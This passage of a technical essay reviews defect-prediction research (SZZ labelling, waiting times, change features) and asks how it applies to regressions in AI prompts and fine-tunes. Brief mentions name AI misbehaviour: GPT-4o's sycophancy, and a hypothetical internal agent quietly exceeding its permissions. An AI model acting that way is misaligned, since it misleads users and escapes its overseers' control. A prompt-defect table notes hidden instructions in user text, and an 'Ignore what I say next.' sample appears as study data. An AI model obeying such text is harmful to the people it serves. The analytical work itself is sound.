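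Risse and Böhme replaced the fixed rules with an AI agent, SZZ-Agent. It starts with the candidate commits from ordinary SZZ and has a language model pick the earliest one that introduced the bug, or reject them all. If the model rejects them all, the agent does a binary search through the full history of every file the fix changed. It reads the code at the midpoint, decides whether the bug was already there, discards half of the history and repeats. Once a few dozen commits remain, it chooses among them directly.

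Risse and Böhme scored the agent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On four established datasets, it beat the previous best method by 9 to 13 percentage points. On bugs in the Linux kernel it scored 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the previous best and 0.54 for the original SZZ. The older repairs might have been in the language model's training data, so they also tested the agent on 100 repairs published after that data ended, and it scored 0.81.

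Bisection was unnecessary. When the agent chose directly from all the candidates, it scored 0.82 on the newer repairs, and the cost per repair fell from $0.67 to $0.33. A simplified agent built this way matched or beat the original on every dataset. It takes short strings from the repair, typically about 20 characters, and searches the old commits for them. In one case the repair only added a check before a function, which gives SZZ nothing to trace. The agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that created the function.

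The simplified agent still got 13 of the 100 newer repairs wrong. In four, the bug came from a file that the repair didn't touch, so the true cause was not among the candidates. In three others, the developers' label looked doubtful.

Another approach is to accept that some labels are wrong and remove the most suspicious ones before training. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels*, with a model called BIC-Hunter. They use cross-validation, training on part of the data and scoring the rest, and filter out examples when the trained model assigns a low probability to the recorded label. They then train a second model, which represents code as a graph of connected lines, on the remaining examples to rank the possible causes. Counting only the top-ranked candidate, recall was 0.827, between 1.7 and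 6.2 percent better than three competing methods.

This filtering could be risky for rare harms. An example's label may conflict with the model's prediction because the label is wrong, or because the example is the only recorded case of an unusual failure. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction*, argue that real labelling errors are probably not random. If people consistently overlook one kind of failure, the wrong labels will be consistent with each other, and cross-validation will not flag them.

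### Why prompts and fine-tunes need other methods

Prompts and tool definitions are text, so a team can trace the history of each line as it would with code. xAI's three lines are a favourable example because experiments had already identified them, so a version history could show who had added them and when.

The fix may also be in a different place from the fault. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the prompt, although the problem came from training. Tracing the edited lines would have led to an earlier author of the prompt, or to nobody if the fix only added text. A prompt line can also be harmless for months until a new model responds to it differently, in which case the last edit to the line long predates the regression.

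Fine-tuning adjusts a huge number of weights together, with no individual lines to trace. A literal search for the last change to the faulty part would therefore nearly always end at the latest training run.

Some failures have no cause in the project's own history. Herbold and colleagues exclude software problems that come from changes in the environment, since no commit introduced them. A supplier's model update is a comparable case for a company that builds on that model, and the company should record the update as a separate change.

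The search agent might carry over better than line tracing. When Risse and Böhme gave SZZ-Agent only the message describing the repair, without the code, it still scored 0.77 on the newer Linux repairs. A language model given an incident report and the recent prompt edits could perhaps list suspect edits in a similar way. Risse and Böhme tested only bugs in C, C++ and Java, so this is an analogy, and confirming a suspect edit would still take an experiment.

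### Reverting, bisecting and reviewing

The most direct experiment is to remove one change from the failing release and measure the unsafe rate again. Doing this for each change in a release with ten changes takes ten extra versions, instead of all 1,024 combinations. As in the previous section, each comparison uses the same test items and repeated runs.

Removing changes one at a time gives misleading answers when two changes interact. Suppose the unsafe rate is 2 percent before the release and 8 percent after it, and two changes, A and B, are under suspicion:

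| | A alone | B alone | A and B | Removing one at a time | Adding one at a time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Harmful only together | 2% | 2% | 8% | Implicates both | Implicates neither |
| Either is enough | 8% | 8% | 8% | Implicates neither | Implicates both |

A team can tell these cases apart by removing each change from the new version and also adding each change to the old one, though this requires twice as many versions. This is practical for prompts and tools, but for a fine-tune, leaving out one part of the training recipe means training the model again. Because training involves chance, the team should also retrain with the full recipe to see how much the unsafe rate varies between runs of the same recipe.

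Bisection suits a long series of small releases. If the oldest version is safe and the newest is not, the team tests the middle one and continues in the half where the problem must have started. For 64 changes, this takes six tests. Detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent acceptable runs takes about 215 runs per version, by the formula in the previous section. Six versions therefore need about 1,300 runs, plus the runs for the original version, while testing all 64 would take nearly 14,000.

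Tests of code usually give a definite answer, but any of the six tests of an AI system can be wrong, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If each is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right only 0.95⁶ = 74 percent of the time. The change the search identifies is therefore worth retesting against the version immediately before it. Bisection also requires that the failure persists once it has appeared, and that the team can still run the old versions, including the supplier's old model.

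When a cause is too expensive to establish by experiment, people have to decide what to blame. Some software projects record these decisions routinely. Since 2013, Linux developers have named the commit at fault when they submit a repair, which has given researchers more than 76,000 pairs of repairs and causes. Mozilla added a field to its bug tracker for the same purpose. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (Petrulio, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 22 months this field yielded checked links among 5,348 sets of commits, where each set contains all the commits for one task, such as a new feature. The paper also cites interviews in which developers said they wanted to know which feature introduced a bug more than which individual commit did. For an AI team, too, a reliable label on a whole release may be more useful than a guess about one change in it.

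Incident reviews can supply labels for changes to AI systems, but their conclusions can change, as Anthropic's did after its cybersecurity incidents. Each label should therefore record its date and whether it rests on an experiment, a reviewer's judgement or only suspicion. If OpenAI can say only that each of several merged changes may have contributed to a regression, "unknown" is a more accurate label for each of them than "harmful" or "clean".

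### What false labels do to the numbers

Even a labeller that rarely blames a harmless change can produce mostly bad "harmful" labels, because there are so many harmless changes to get wrong. Take 1,000 changes, of which 50 are harmful. Suppose the labeller finds 70 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blames 3 percent of the rest. The expected counts are:

| | Label "harmful" | Label "clean" | Total |
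|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly harmful | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 28.5 | 921.5 | 950 |
| Total | 63.5 | 936.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 63.5 "harmful" labels, 28.5 are false, or about 45 percent. By contrast, fewer than 2 percent of the "clean" labels are wrong. With base rate b, a share h of harmful changes found and a share f of harmless ones wrongly blamed, the false share is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb].

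The same labeller would get only 15 percent of its "harmful" labels wrong at a base rate of 20 percent, but 63 percent wrong at a base rate of 2.5 percent.

These errors also distort the predictor's measured performance. The predictor in the first section's example flagged 60 percent of harmful changes and 10 percent of harmless ones, with a true precision of 24 percent. If the labelling errors are unrelated to what it flags, it flags 21 of the 35 correctly blamed changes and about 3 of the 28.5 wrongly blamed ones. Its measured recall is then 38 percent instead of 60, and its measured precision is 19 percent instead of 24.

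Labelling errors can also make a predictor look better than it is. If the labeller tends to blame large changes and the predictor tends to flag them, the predictor might flag half of the wrongly blamed changes. With the same total number of flags, its measured precision would be 28 percent, higher than its true precision, because the predictor and the labeller make the same mistakes.

Retesting the blamed changes removes most of the false labels. Suppose the team reverts each of the 63 or 64 blamed changes and retests, and this confirms 90 percent of the truly harmful ones and 5 percent of the others. About 31.5 true and 1.4 false labels remain, so about 4 percent are wrong. This takes far fewer tests than checking all 1,000 changes, but it misses the 15 harmful changes that nobody blamed and wrongly clears another 3 or 4.

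### How long to wait before calling a change clean

A failure that nobody has noticed yet looks the same as no failure. *Verification latency* is the delay between making a change and learning its true label. Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, handle it with a fixed *waiting time* of w days. Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, set out the three cases:

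- If no failure surfaces within w days, the change gets the label "clean" on day w.
- If a failure surfaces earlier, the change gets the label "harmful" on that day, and the predictor can learn from it at once.
- If a failure surfaces after day w, the change has already entered the training data as clean. It now enters again as harmful.

The choice of w is a compromise. Take ten invented harmful changes whose failures surface after 2, 5, 9, 16, 28, 45, 70, 88, 150 and 400 days:

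| | Waiting time 30 days | Waiting time 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Harmful" from the start | 5 | 8 |
| "Clean" at first, corrected later | 5 | 2 |
| Total days with the wrong label | 603 | 370 |
| Delay before a harmless change gets its label | 30 days | 90 days |

The longer wait prevents three wrong labels, but it delays the labels for harmless changes by two months. A team that makes one change a day would therefore have an additional 60 or so recent changes without a label. Any recent changes with a label would all be marked "harmful", because only failures produce a label early. Calculating the failure rate from these labels alone would give 100%.

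Cabral and colleagues measured delays in ten open-source projects on GitHub, which ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. The median ranged from 15 days in Brackets, a text editor, to 416.5 days in Spring Integration. They chose 90 days as the waiting time and describe the medians in eight of the ten projects as below or close to that. Four of those medians were below 90 days, and the other four were between 97 and 117. With a 90-day wait, more than half of the harmful changes in six of the ten projects would therefore first enter the training data as clean. In every project, the slowest quarter took about 140 days or longer.

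(Cabral and Minku list a median of 139.5 days for Brackets. That figure matches the upper quartile in the earlier paper, so it is probably a copying error.)

These delays run from the change to its repair, so they include the time developers took to fix a known bug. But they leave out bugs that nobody had found by the end of the study, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. The dates also depend on SZZ, and if it attributes an old bug to a recent edit, the recorded delay will be too short.

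Cabral and colleagues did not want to wait longer than 90 days because the features associated with failure change over time (concept drift), so old examples may mislead the predictor. Later work on an overlapping set of projects used a wait of only 15 days.

### Delays in AI incidents

Two of the failures from the opening section surfaced much faster. OpenAI's staff could see the sycophancy two to three days after the release of 24 and 25 April 2025, and the company completed the rollback on about the fourth or fifth day. xAI disabled Grok 16 hours after its faulty update. The delay can't be measured for the third case, Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because it has no recorded change to count from.

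That leaves two usable records, too few to set a waiting time. They are also unlikely to be typical, because both systems had a huge public audience and both failures were obvious in ordinary conversations. An internal agent that occasionally exceeds its permissions could do so unnoticed for months, and the company might never publish the incident. Recent records also lack slow failures because a change made six months ago cannot yet have a known delay of a year.

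For AI systems it makes more sense to count uses than days. As the previous section showed, n clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate near 3/n. An agent that runs 50 times a day completes 1,500 runs in 30 days, so a month without failures is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 500. After 90 days the limit is 1 in 1,500. A service with a million conversations a day reaches both limits within minutes. These limits assume that somebody would notice every failure, which is optimistic for subtle ones.

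A company may also withdraw a change before its waiting time is over. If it replaces a fine-tuned model three weeks into a 90-day wait, the team should record how much use the model had and leave the label open, unless it tests the old version further.

### Shortening the wait by inspecting flagged changes

Waiting is unnecessary if someone checks the change straight away. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, point out that developers who use a predictor would do this anyway. When the predictor flags a change, the developer who made it inspects the code, and the result serves as a label. Unflagged changes still go through the waiting-time scheme.

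They tested this method against waiting alone in 14 GitHub projects, using a waiting time of 15 days. Their main measure was the G-mean, the geometric mean of recall on harmful changes and recall on clean ones. Immediate labels raised the G-mean in 11 projects, by as much as 13 percent, and lowered it in three by less than 2 percent. The benefit remained significant when reviewers missed 10 percent of the harmful changes they inspected. Inspecting a random 60 percent of the flagged changes was also enough for a significant gain.

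One variant has developers inspect changes more often when the predictor is more confident about them. If the predictor gives a change a 68 percent chance of being harmful and a 32 percent chance of being clean, the developer inspects it with a 68 − 32 = 36 percent probability. This roughly halved the inspection effort without a significant loss in performance. It also found more bugs than inspecting a random half of the flagged changes. In the Django project, reviewers would have inspected 47 percent of all harmful changes instead of 31 percent.

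Song and colleagues used SZZ labels to simulate the reviewers, with no developers taking part, and assumed that a reviewer might miss a bug but would never blame a harmless change. They had pairs of annotators check the bug-fix labels on a sample of 100 changes per project, and SZZ agreed with the pairs about as well as the pairs agreed with each other. But the annotators accepted the bug tracker's classification of reports as bugs or not, and misclassified reports were the largest source of error in the Apache projects.

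For a prompt change or a fine-tune, safety tests on the versions before and after take the place of an inspection, because reading the change is not enough to label it. A failed test can give a label within a day or two. A pass is weaker evidence, especially for rare harms, so a change that passes should still go through the waiting time. If a gate blocks the change, its behaviour in real use remains unknown.

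Early labels also come only from changes that the predictor flagged. In the first section's example, the predictor left 875 changes unflagged, and 20 of those were harmful. Testing a random sample of the unflagged changes would give an independent check on what the predictor misses, but the team would have to test about 120 of the 875 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 20 harmful changes.

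## Which features of a code change predict a defect

Once past changes have labels, a predictor needs measurements that separate the harmful ones from the rest. For code, most researchers start from the 14 measures in Kamei and colleagues' 2013 study, which Hesamolhokama and colleagues still describe as the standard set. Kamei and colleagues chose measures that had worked in earlier research and sorted them into five families:

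| Family | Features | Why they might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems changed; directories changed; files changed; entropy (how evenly the edit spreads over the files) | The developer has to keep track of every place that needs changing |
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files before the change | More new code leaves more room for mistakes |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Files that had bugs before tend to have more |
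| History | Developers who edited the files before; average time since the files last changed; number of distinct commits that last changed them | Files that many people have edited contain more defects |
| Experience | The developer's earlier changes; the same count weighted towards recent years; earlier changes to the same subsystems | Experienced programmers may make fewer mistakes |

Most of these are simple counts. Entropy takes a short calculation. If pₖ is the share of the changed lines that fall in file k, then

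H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

A change of 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46. Dividing by log₂ 3, the maximum for three files, gives 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 58, 1 and 1 lines scores 0.15 on the same scale. Recent experience is the sum of a developer's earlier changes, each divided by one plus its age in years, so three changes this year, four last year and three the year before count as 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

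Kamei and colleagues dropped directories changed and recent experience because these features nearly duplicated others. They divided lines added and deleted by the length of the files, and took logarithms of the numerical features to reduce the influence of extreme values. They then balanced the training data by discarding clean changes at random until half the examples were harmful. They tested the model with ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the changes, tests on the rest and repeats this for each tenth.

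Precision averaged 34 percent. The harmful changes that the models missed mostly touched few files or were not bug fixes.

### One commit, worked through

To see how logistic regression scores a change, take a commit that fixes a bug by adding 40 lines across three files, which last changed four days earlier on average. The weights here are invented:

| Feature | Value used | Weight | Contribution |
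|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 1 | −2.0 | −2.00 |
| Files changed | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.6 | +0.66 |
| Lines added | ln 40 = 3.69 | 0.4 | +1.48 |
| Bug fix | 1 | 0.5 | +0.50 |
| Days since last change | ln 4 = 1.39 | −0.3 | −0.42 |
| **Score z** | | | **0.22** |

The probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·²²) = 55 percent, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the commit. If the commit were not a bug fix, z would be −0.28 and the probability 43 percent, below the threshold. Raising e to the power of a weight gives the *odds ratio*. Being a fix multiplies the odds of a defect by e⁰·⁵ = 1.65 if everything else stays the same. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature raises risk. In the Bugzilla project, Kamei and colleagues found a ratio of 2.09 for the number of subsystems changed.

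The 55 percent overstates the commit's real chance of being harmful, because half the training examples were harmful and far fewer real changes are. Multiplying the odds by b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate, corrects for this. A probability of 55 percent means odds of about 1.22. With a base rate of 5 percent, the corrected odds are 1.22/19, or a probability of about 6 percent. The correction does not change how the changes are ranked, but showing developers the raw score would badly exaggerate the danger.

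### Does it help to read the code?

None of the 14 features depends on what the code does. DeepJIT, a 2019 model, instead applies neural networks to the commit message and the edited code. According to *TraceJIT* (Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024), DeepJIT's developers reported improvements in ROC-AUC of about 10 to 14 percent on two projects, Qt and OpenStack. CC2Vec, a 2020 model, processes added and removed code separately, and its developers reported a further gain of more than 7 percent on the same projects.

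Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, tested both models on 310,370 changes from six projects. They also built a deliberately simple rival, LApredict, which is a logistic regression with lines added as its only feature. These are the average ROC-AUC scores:

| Method | Trained on the same project | Trained on other projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| LApredict (lines added only) | 0.725 | 0.725 |
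| DeepJIT | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| CC2Vec | 0.706 | 0.677 |
| Deep belief network, traditional features | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression, traditional features | 0.673 | 0.649 |

LApredict's lead over DeepJIT is small. In within-project prediction, LApredict came first on four of the six projects, while DeepJIT did best on Eclipse Platform and CC2Vec on Go. But LApredict trained about 81,000 times faster than CC2Vec, whose extra computation produced no overall improvement.

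LApredict's two scores are identical because ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks changes. The model's single feature is lines added, so any positive weight produces the same ranking. A team could therefore produce that ranking without any labels, by sorting changes by lines added.

Zeng and colleagues also found that DeepJIT's published program did not use the content of the code. It replaced each changed file with the same fixed label, up to ten per commit, so it was in effect counting files. When they used the real code instead, the average ROC-AUC on Qt and OpenStack fell from 0.771 to 0.744. Commit messages were somewhat more useful. In Qt, the model gave weight to "task-number", a term that marks a commit as a bug fix or a new feature.

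Papers on later models also report large gains over DeepJIT. *Defect Identification, Categorization, and Repair* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports an F1 score 39 percent higher for its model, CompDefect. The study compared CompDefect with DeepJIT and CC2Vec at identifying simple bugs in single statements, so it does not show whether CompDefect would beat a count of added lines on ordinary commits. Other recent models combine text with the traditional measures. JITLine and JIT-Fine, for example, both use all 14 (*Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, 2025).

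### Measuring the code in more detail

Measuring changes to a program's structure is a middle option between counting lines and training a neural network on the text. A parser can break a program down into a *syntax tree*, whose nodes are units such as loops, conditions and function calls. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) compared three sets of features on six open-source projects. The standard set had 18 features, including four about code review. The workflow set had 15 features describing the pull request (the group of commits that a developer submits together), such as its total size and the time since the last release. The third set had 18 features, which counted changed functions and syntax-tree nodes and measured how deeply the edits were nested.

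The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and the measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In cross-validation, the average score was 0.38 with the standard features, 0.32 with the workflow features, 0.39 with the syntax features and 0.45 with all three sets together. The combined set was on average 21 percent better than the standard one. The average improvement was 42 percent when the models trained on one six-month period and predicted the next, so the benefit does not depend on mixing old and new changes at random. DeepJIT did worse than the models using the combined set on every measure but one.

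Even with detailed features, precision was low because harmful commits were rare. In Jenkins, they made up 4.3 percent of all commits. In a test on the final six months of its data, a model using the combined feature set caught 73 percent of the harmful commits, but only 9 percent of the commits it flagged were harmful.

### The Prime Video study

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all software releases, even harmless ones, during major live broadcasts. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a predictor could identify the risky changes. Meta has its own diff risk score for this purpose. After an incident, Amazon's engineers must write a report that names the commits responsible. Kurup and colleagues started with 377 reports and found 149 risky commits that they could link to incidents with high confidence. They added 2,831 safe commits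 so that risky ones made up about 5 percent of the dataset, matching the natural rate.

The 28 features describe only the code and the edit, and leave out the developer and the history of the files. They fall into three groups:

- code structure, such as file length, nesting depth, number of functions and number of possible paths through the code;
- change volume, such as lines added or deleted and files changed;
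- the type of change and the number of violations of style rules.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted the numerical features, which saved writing a separate tool for each programming language. On 60 samples, its values correlated at 0.73 with those from conventional scripts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Random forest | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
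| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with six examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 0.261 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.145 |

Boosted trees are small decision trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They can pick up combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. Logistic regression did little better than flagging every commit, which would score about 0.095. The language model received the edit, its description, the extracted features and some business context. It caught almost as many risky commits as the boosted trees, but more than four in five of its flags were false alarms. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.216 with the same kind of prompt. Both language models date from 2025, so a current one might well do better.

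To see which features mattered, Kurup and colleagues retrained the boosted trees on parts of the set:

| Features | F1 |
|---|---:|
| All 28 | 0.846 |
| Without code structure | 0.781 |
| Without change volume | 0.848 |
| Without change type and style | 0.832 |
| Code structure only | 0.809 |
| Change type and style only | 0.743 |
| Change volume only | 0.565 |

Scores had a spread of 0.07 across the ten folds, so most of the small differences mean little. The gap between structure alone and volume alone is much too large to dismiss as variation between folds.

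The overall accuracy is harder to trust. It comes from ten-fold cross-validation, which lets a model train on later commits and test on earlier ones, and this may inflate the scores. The paper also reports a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788 on "held-out 2024 production data", but these match the cross-validation results to three decimals, so they hardly count as a separate test. On a public dataset of 22,300 Apache commits, the boosted trees scored 0.771, again with cross-validation.

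Random splitting may also favour structural features in particular. The 149 risky commits came from 100 code reviews, so related commits could end up in both the training and the test data. A file's length and number of functions change little from one commit to the next, so a flexible model could use them to identify files from the training data. Kurup and colleagues do not test for this, though they could by keeping all commits to the same file on one side of the split.

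### How much of the signal is size?

Lines added was the best single feature for Zeng and colleagues, yet change volume was the weakest group of features at Prime Video. Different labeling methods may partly explain this. Zeng and colleagues labeled changes with SZZ. As Morita and colleagues point out, a large change contains more lines that a later repair could touch, so SZZ is more likely to label it as the source of a defect. Prime Video's labels came from engineers who had investigated each incident.

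The features also differ. Kurup and colleagues averaged the numerical features over the files in a commit, so adding 20 lines to each of ten files would apparently count the same as adding 20 lines to one. Averaging removes much of the information in LApredict's total of added lines. Their code-structure group also includes file length, which is a measure of size, though of the file and not the edit.

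Many features that sound more sophisticated partly measure the size of the change. Bludau and Pretschner found that the number of syntax nodes added was among the three most important features in all six projects, but this is essentially a finer count of added code. The maximum depth of the added nodes ranked in the top three in five projects, and a longer edit is more likely to include a deeply nested line. A team can check whether such a feature helps predict defects beyond size by comparing harmful and harmless changes of similar length.

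A size-based predictor will also miss defects introduced by small changes. Zeng and colleagues describe a commit to the code-review tool Gerrit that replaced, in a single line, a database request with a variable. Two years later, developers discovered that the variable sometimes held only part of the data.

A small edit, such as changing `i--` to `i++`, can change which lines run in files that nobody edited. Morita and colleagues tried to catch such changes by running a project's tests before and after each commit and recording which lines started or stopped running. The counts of unedited lines that did so had little or no correlation with the size of the commit. Adding these behavioural features to a standard set raised ROC-AUC from 0.674 to 0.714 in Apache Commons Lang and from 0.762 to 0.772 in Commons Math, in tests that always trained on older commits.

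These results modestly support measuring behaviour directly. Lang had only 54 defective commits, and its PR-AUC barely changed. In Math, clean commits changed the behaviour of more unedited lines than defective commits did, the reverse of what Morita and colleagues expected. Running the tests took almost five minutes per commit in Lang and over an hour in Math.

Even where size predicts defects, reviewing the largest changes first can be a poor use of time. A reviewer who has time to read 200 lines could read one 200-line change with a 60 percent chance of being harmful, or ten 20-line changes with a 10 percent chance each. The first option covers 0.6 harmful changes on average, and the second covers 1.0.

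Kamei and colleagues measured this effect by counting the harmful changes that reviewers would find if they read 20 percent of all changed lines. Reviewers would find 20 percent of the harmful changes by reading in random order. If they started with the changes most likely to be harmful, according to the model's predictions, they would find only 5 percent in the open-source projects and 8 percent in the commercial ones. With a model trained to predict risk per changed line, they would find 28 percent in the open-source projects and 43 percent in the commercial ones.

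Sorting changes by size, smallest first, can also do well on this measure. In the projects Bludau and Pretschner studied, sorting by lines changed found 54 percent of the harmful commits on average, the same as a random forest with the standard features. A random forest with all the features found 62 percent. Sorting also produced many more false alarms, and a reviewer who works through dozens of tiny commits has to understand a new context for each one.

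The number of lines changed is a questionable measure of the effort needed to check a change to an AI system, because a full safety suite takes about as long to run for a one-word prompt edit as for a complete rewrite. If testing takes most of the effort, ranking changes only by their probability of causing a regression makes more sense than it does for code review.

### What holds up across projects

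The amount of code added and the number of files changed predict defects most consistently. Both were associated with higher risk in Kamei and colleagues' open-source and commercial projects, although they measured added code relative to file length. LApredict, which uses only the number of added lines, was within 0.03 of the best ROC-AUC on every project that Zeng and colleagues tested. The length and structure of the existing files also recur as predictors. File length was among the top three features in four of Bludau and Pretschner's six projects, and structural features were the strongest group at Prime Video, although there are doubts about that test.

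History and experience depend much more on the project. Kamei and colleagues found these effects, with no significant effect in the remaining projects:

| Feature | Six open-source projects | Five commercial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time since the files last changed | Lowers risk in 6 | Raises risk in 2 |
| More previous developers | Lowers risk in 2 | Raises risk in 3 |
| More experienced developer | Lowers risk in 3, raises it in 2 | Raises risk in 1 |

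Kamei and colleagues suggest that working practices explain the reversals. Companies often count only the bugs that customers report after a release. If developers do most of their work well before the release and then stop making changes, older changes will cause most of those bugs. Companies also tend to give each file an owner, so a long list of previous developers may mean that many non-experts have edited the file.

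Changes by more experienced developers can be riskier because those developers get the hardest work. In five Java projects, *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits* found that bug-inducing commits came from more experienced developers, who also made more complex changes. The odds ratio for experience depends on the other features in the model, so adding a good measure of complexity could reverse the apparent effect of experience.

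Kamei and colleagues found that bug fixes carried a higher risk of introducing defects in four of the six open-source projects, but they did not find that being a bug fix was a consistent factor in the commercial projects.

Using more features can make a model worse. Ng and Cheng (2020), in *Investigation of Dataset Features for Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, trained a small neural network on part of Kamei and colleagues' data. Recall on Bugzilla was 57 percent with only file length and time since the last change, and 34 percent with the ten features that earlier studies had recommended. They reported recall without precision, so the two-feature model may have had higher recall simply because it flagged more changes.

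A team can train a model on data from other projects, but Kamei, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) found that this tends to work best when researchers select the data carefully. For features whose effect can reverse, such as experience, the team needs enough of its own labelled changes to estimate the direction. It also has to check the direction again later, because the importance of features shifts over time. A new project can start by ranking changes by lines added, then keep another feature only if it improves predictions on later changes.

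## Features for changes to prompts and agent tools

No published predictor appears to have been trained on past changes to prompts or agent tools that were labelled for safety. Researchers have published histories of prompt edits without safety labels, and experiments that compared safety across a few prompts and harnesses. The experiments suggest which features a predictor would need, but not how accurate it would be.

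*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes made in 243 GitHub projects up to August 2024. It checked whether edits made a prompt inconsistent and whether the model then responded as the developer intended, but it did not measure safety. Developers mentioned only 21.9 percent of the changes in their commit messages, sometimes with no more than "Tweak prompts", so a feature for the purpose of an edit would often be blank. A language model can guess the purpose from the edit, but the best earlier attempts, which the paper followed, were only 51 percent accurate at sorting commits into new features, bug fixes and refactorings.

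*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyses 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its own system prompts, which gives 19 documented edits across two series of Claude models. The average edit added and removed about 1,300 to 1,400 words in total. The paper leaves open whether such differences change a model's behaviour, so these edits have no labels either. The published text may also be only a small part of what the model receives. For five Claude models with both a published and a leaked prompt, the leaked one was on average 6.6 times as long, and most of the extra text concerned tools.

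A company could start building the missing labelled history with little extra work by saving the expected effects of each prompt edit next to the measured results. *SafeEvolve* (2026) includes a template for having a language model revise an agent's safety prompt. Along with the new text, the output must include the expected effect on safety, the expected risk to usefulness and how to undo the edit. The template also forbids changing the tools in the same edit, which makes the effect easier to attribute.

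### Defects visible in the text

One way to find candidate features is to list the ways a prompt can go wrong. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these defects into six groups. The last column of the table below adds a feature a team could record for each group.

| Group | Example | Possible feature |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and intent | Two instructions contradict each other | New conflicts created by the edit |
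| Input and content | A user's text contains hidden instructions | Whether untrusted text enters the prompt |
| Structure and formatting | Company rules and user text share one block | Whether the two remain separate |
| Context and memory | Early rules drop out of a long conversation | Prompt length as a share of the model's limit |
| Performance and efficiency | The prompt contains too many examples | Number of examples |
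| Maintainability and engineering | An untested edit causes a regression | Whether tests cover the edited part |

Tian and colleagues compiled the list from published research and suppliers' guidelines. The list doesn't show how common each defect is or how often it leads to unsafe behaviour, so the features in the table are hypotheses.

Some of these features are also hard to measure. Patsakis and colleagues searched automatically for conflicting instructions and found that 286 of the 407 prompts asked for both brevity and thoroughness. A warning that applies to 70 percent of prompts is of little use, and the two instructions may well refer to different situations. Only 15 prompts combined safety rules with language about unrestricted content, which looks like a more useful signal. Sorting the text by topic is also error-prone. Their classifier was right on 73 percent of a sample of 48 passages,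 including four of the six it had labelled as safety policy.

### Estimating the effect of each instruction

A team can measure what each part of a prompt does by testing many versions with different parts left out. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, fit this equation to the results:

yₖ = β₀ + Σₗ Σⱼ βₗⱼ xₗⱼₖ + eₖ.

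Here yₖ is the model's score with prompt version k. The variable xₗⱼₖ is 1 if that version has text j at position l, and 0 otherwise. The weight βₗⱼ is the estimated effect of including that text, β₀ is the estimated score with none of the optional texts, and eₖ is the error.

They tested the method on a single sum, "3+2=". Each prompt could begin with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any subset of ten solved sums, five of which had wrong answers. This gives 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 versions. The score was the probability of the model's next token being "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt was the sum alone.

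| Text included | Effect on Mistral-7B | Effect on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| Correct rule for addition | +0.176 | +0.130 |
| Wrong rule for addition | +0.134 | +0.069 |
| Wrong example, "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |

The "math expert" line raised one model's score slightly and lowered the other's a lot. An instruction to subtract when adding raised both models' scores. Someone reading these instructions would probably have guessed several of their effects wrong. The effects of the solved sums were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two models.

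The equation explained about three quarters of the variation in scores, but it assumes that each text has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. It also gives the wrong score for the sum on its own, which is exactly 1 by definition. The equation's prediction for that case is β₀, and the fitted values were 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. Lauziere and colleagues also fitted versions with extra terms for combinations of examples. Most of the pairs of wrong examples that their procedure kept did less damage together than their separate effects would suggest.

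The method allows logistic regression, so a team could apply it to safety by scoring each reply as harmful or not. Each removable line doubles the number of prompt versions, so a prompt with 12 such lines has 4,096 versions, and testing each on 50 requests takes 204,800 replies. Testing a random sample of versions would require fewer replies, but the estimates would still apply only to the model tested. The one-digit sum example doesn't show how well the method would work on refusals.

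### Safety instructions and the cost to harmless requests

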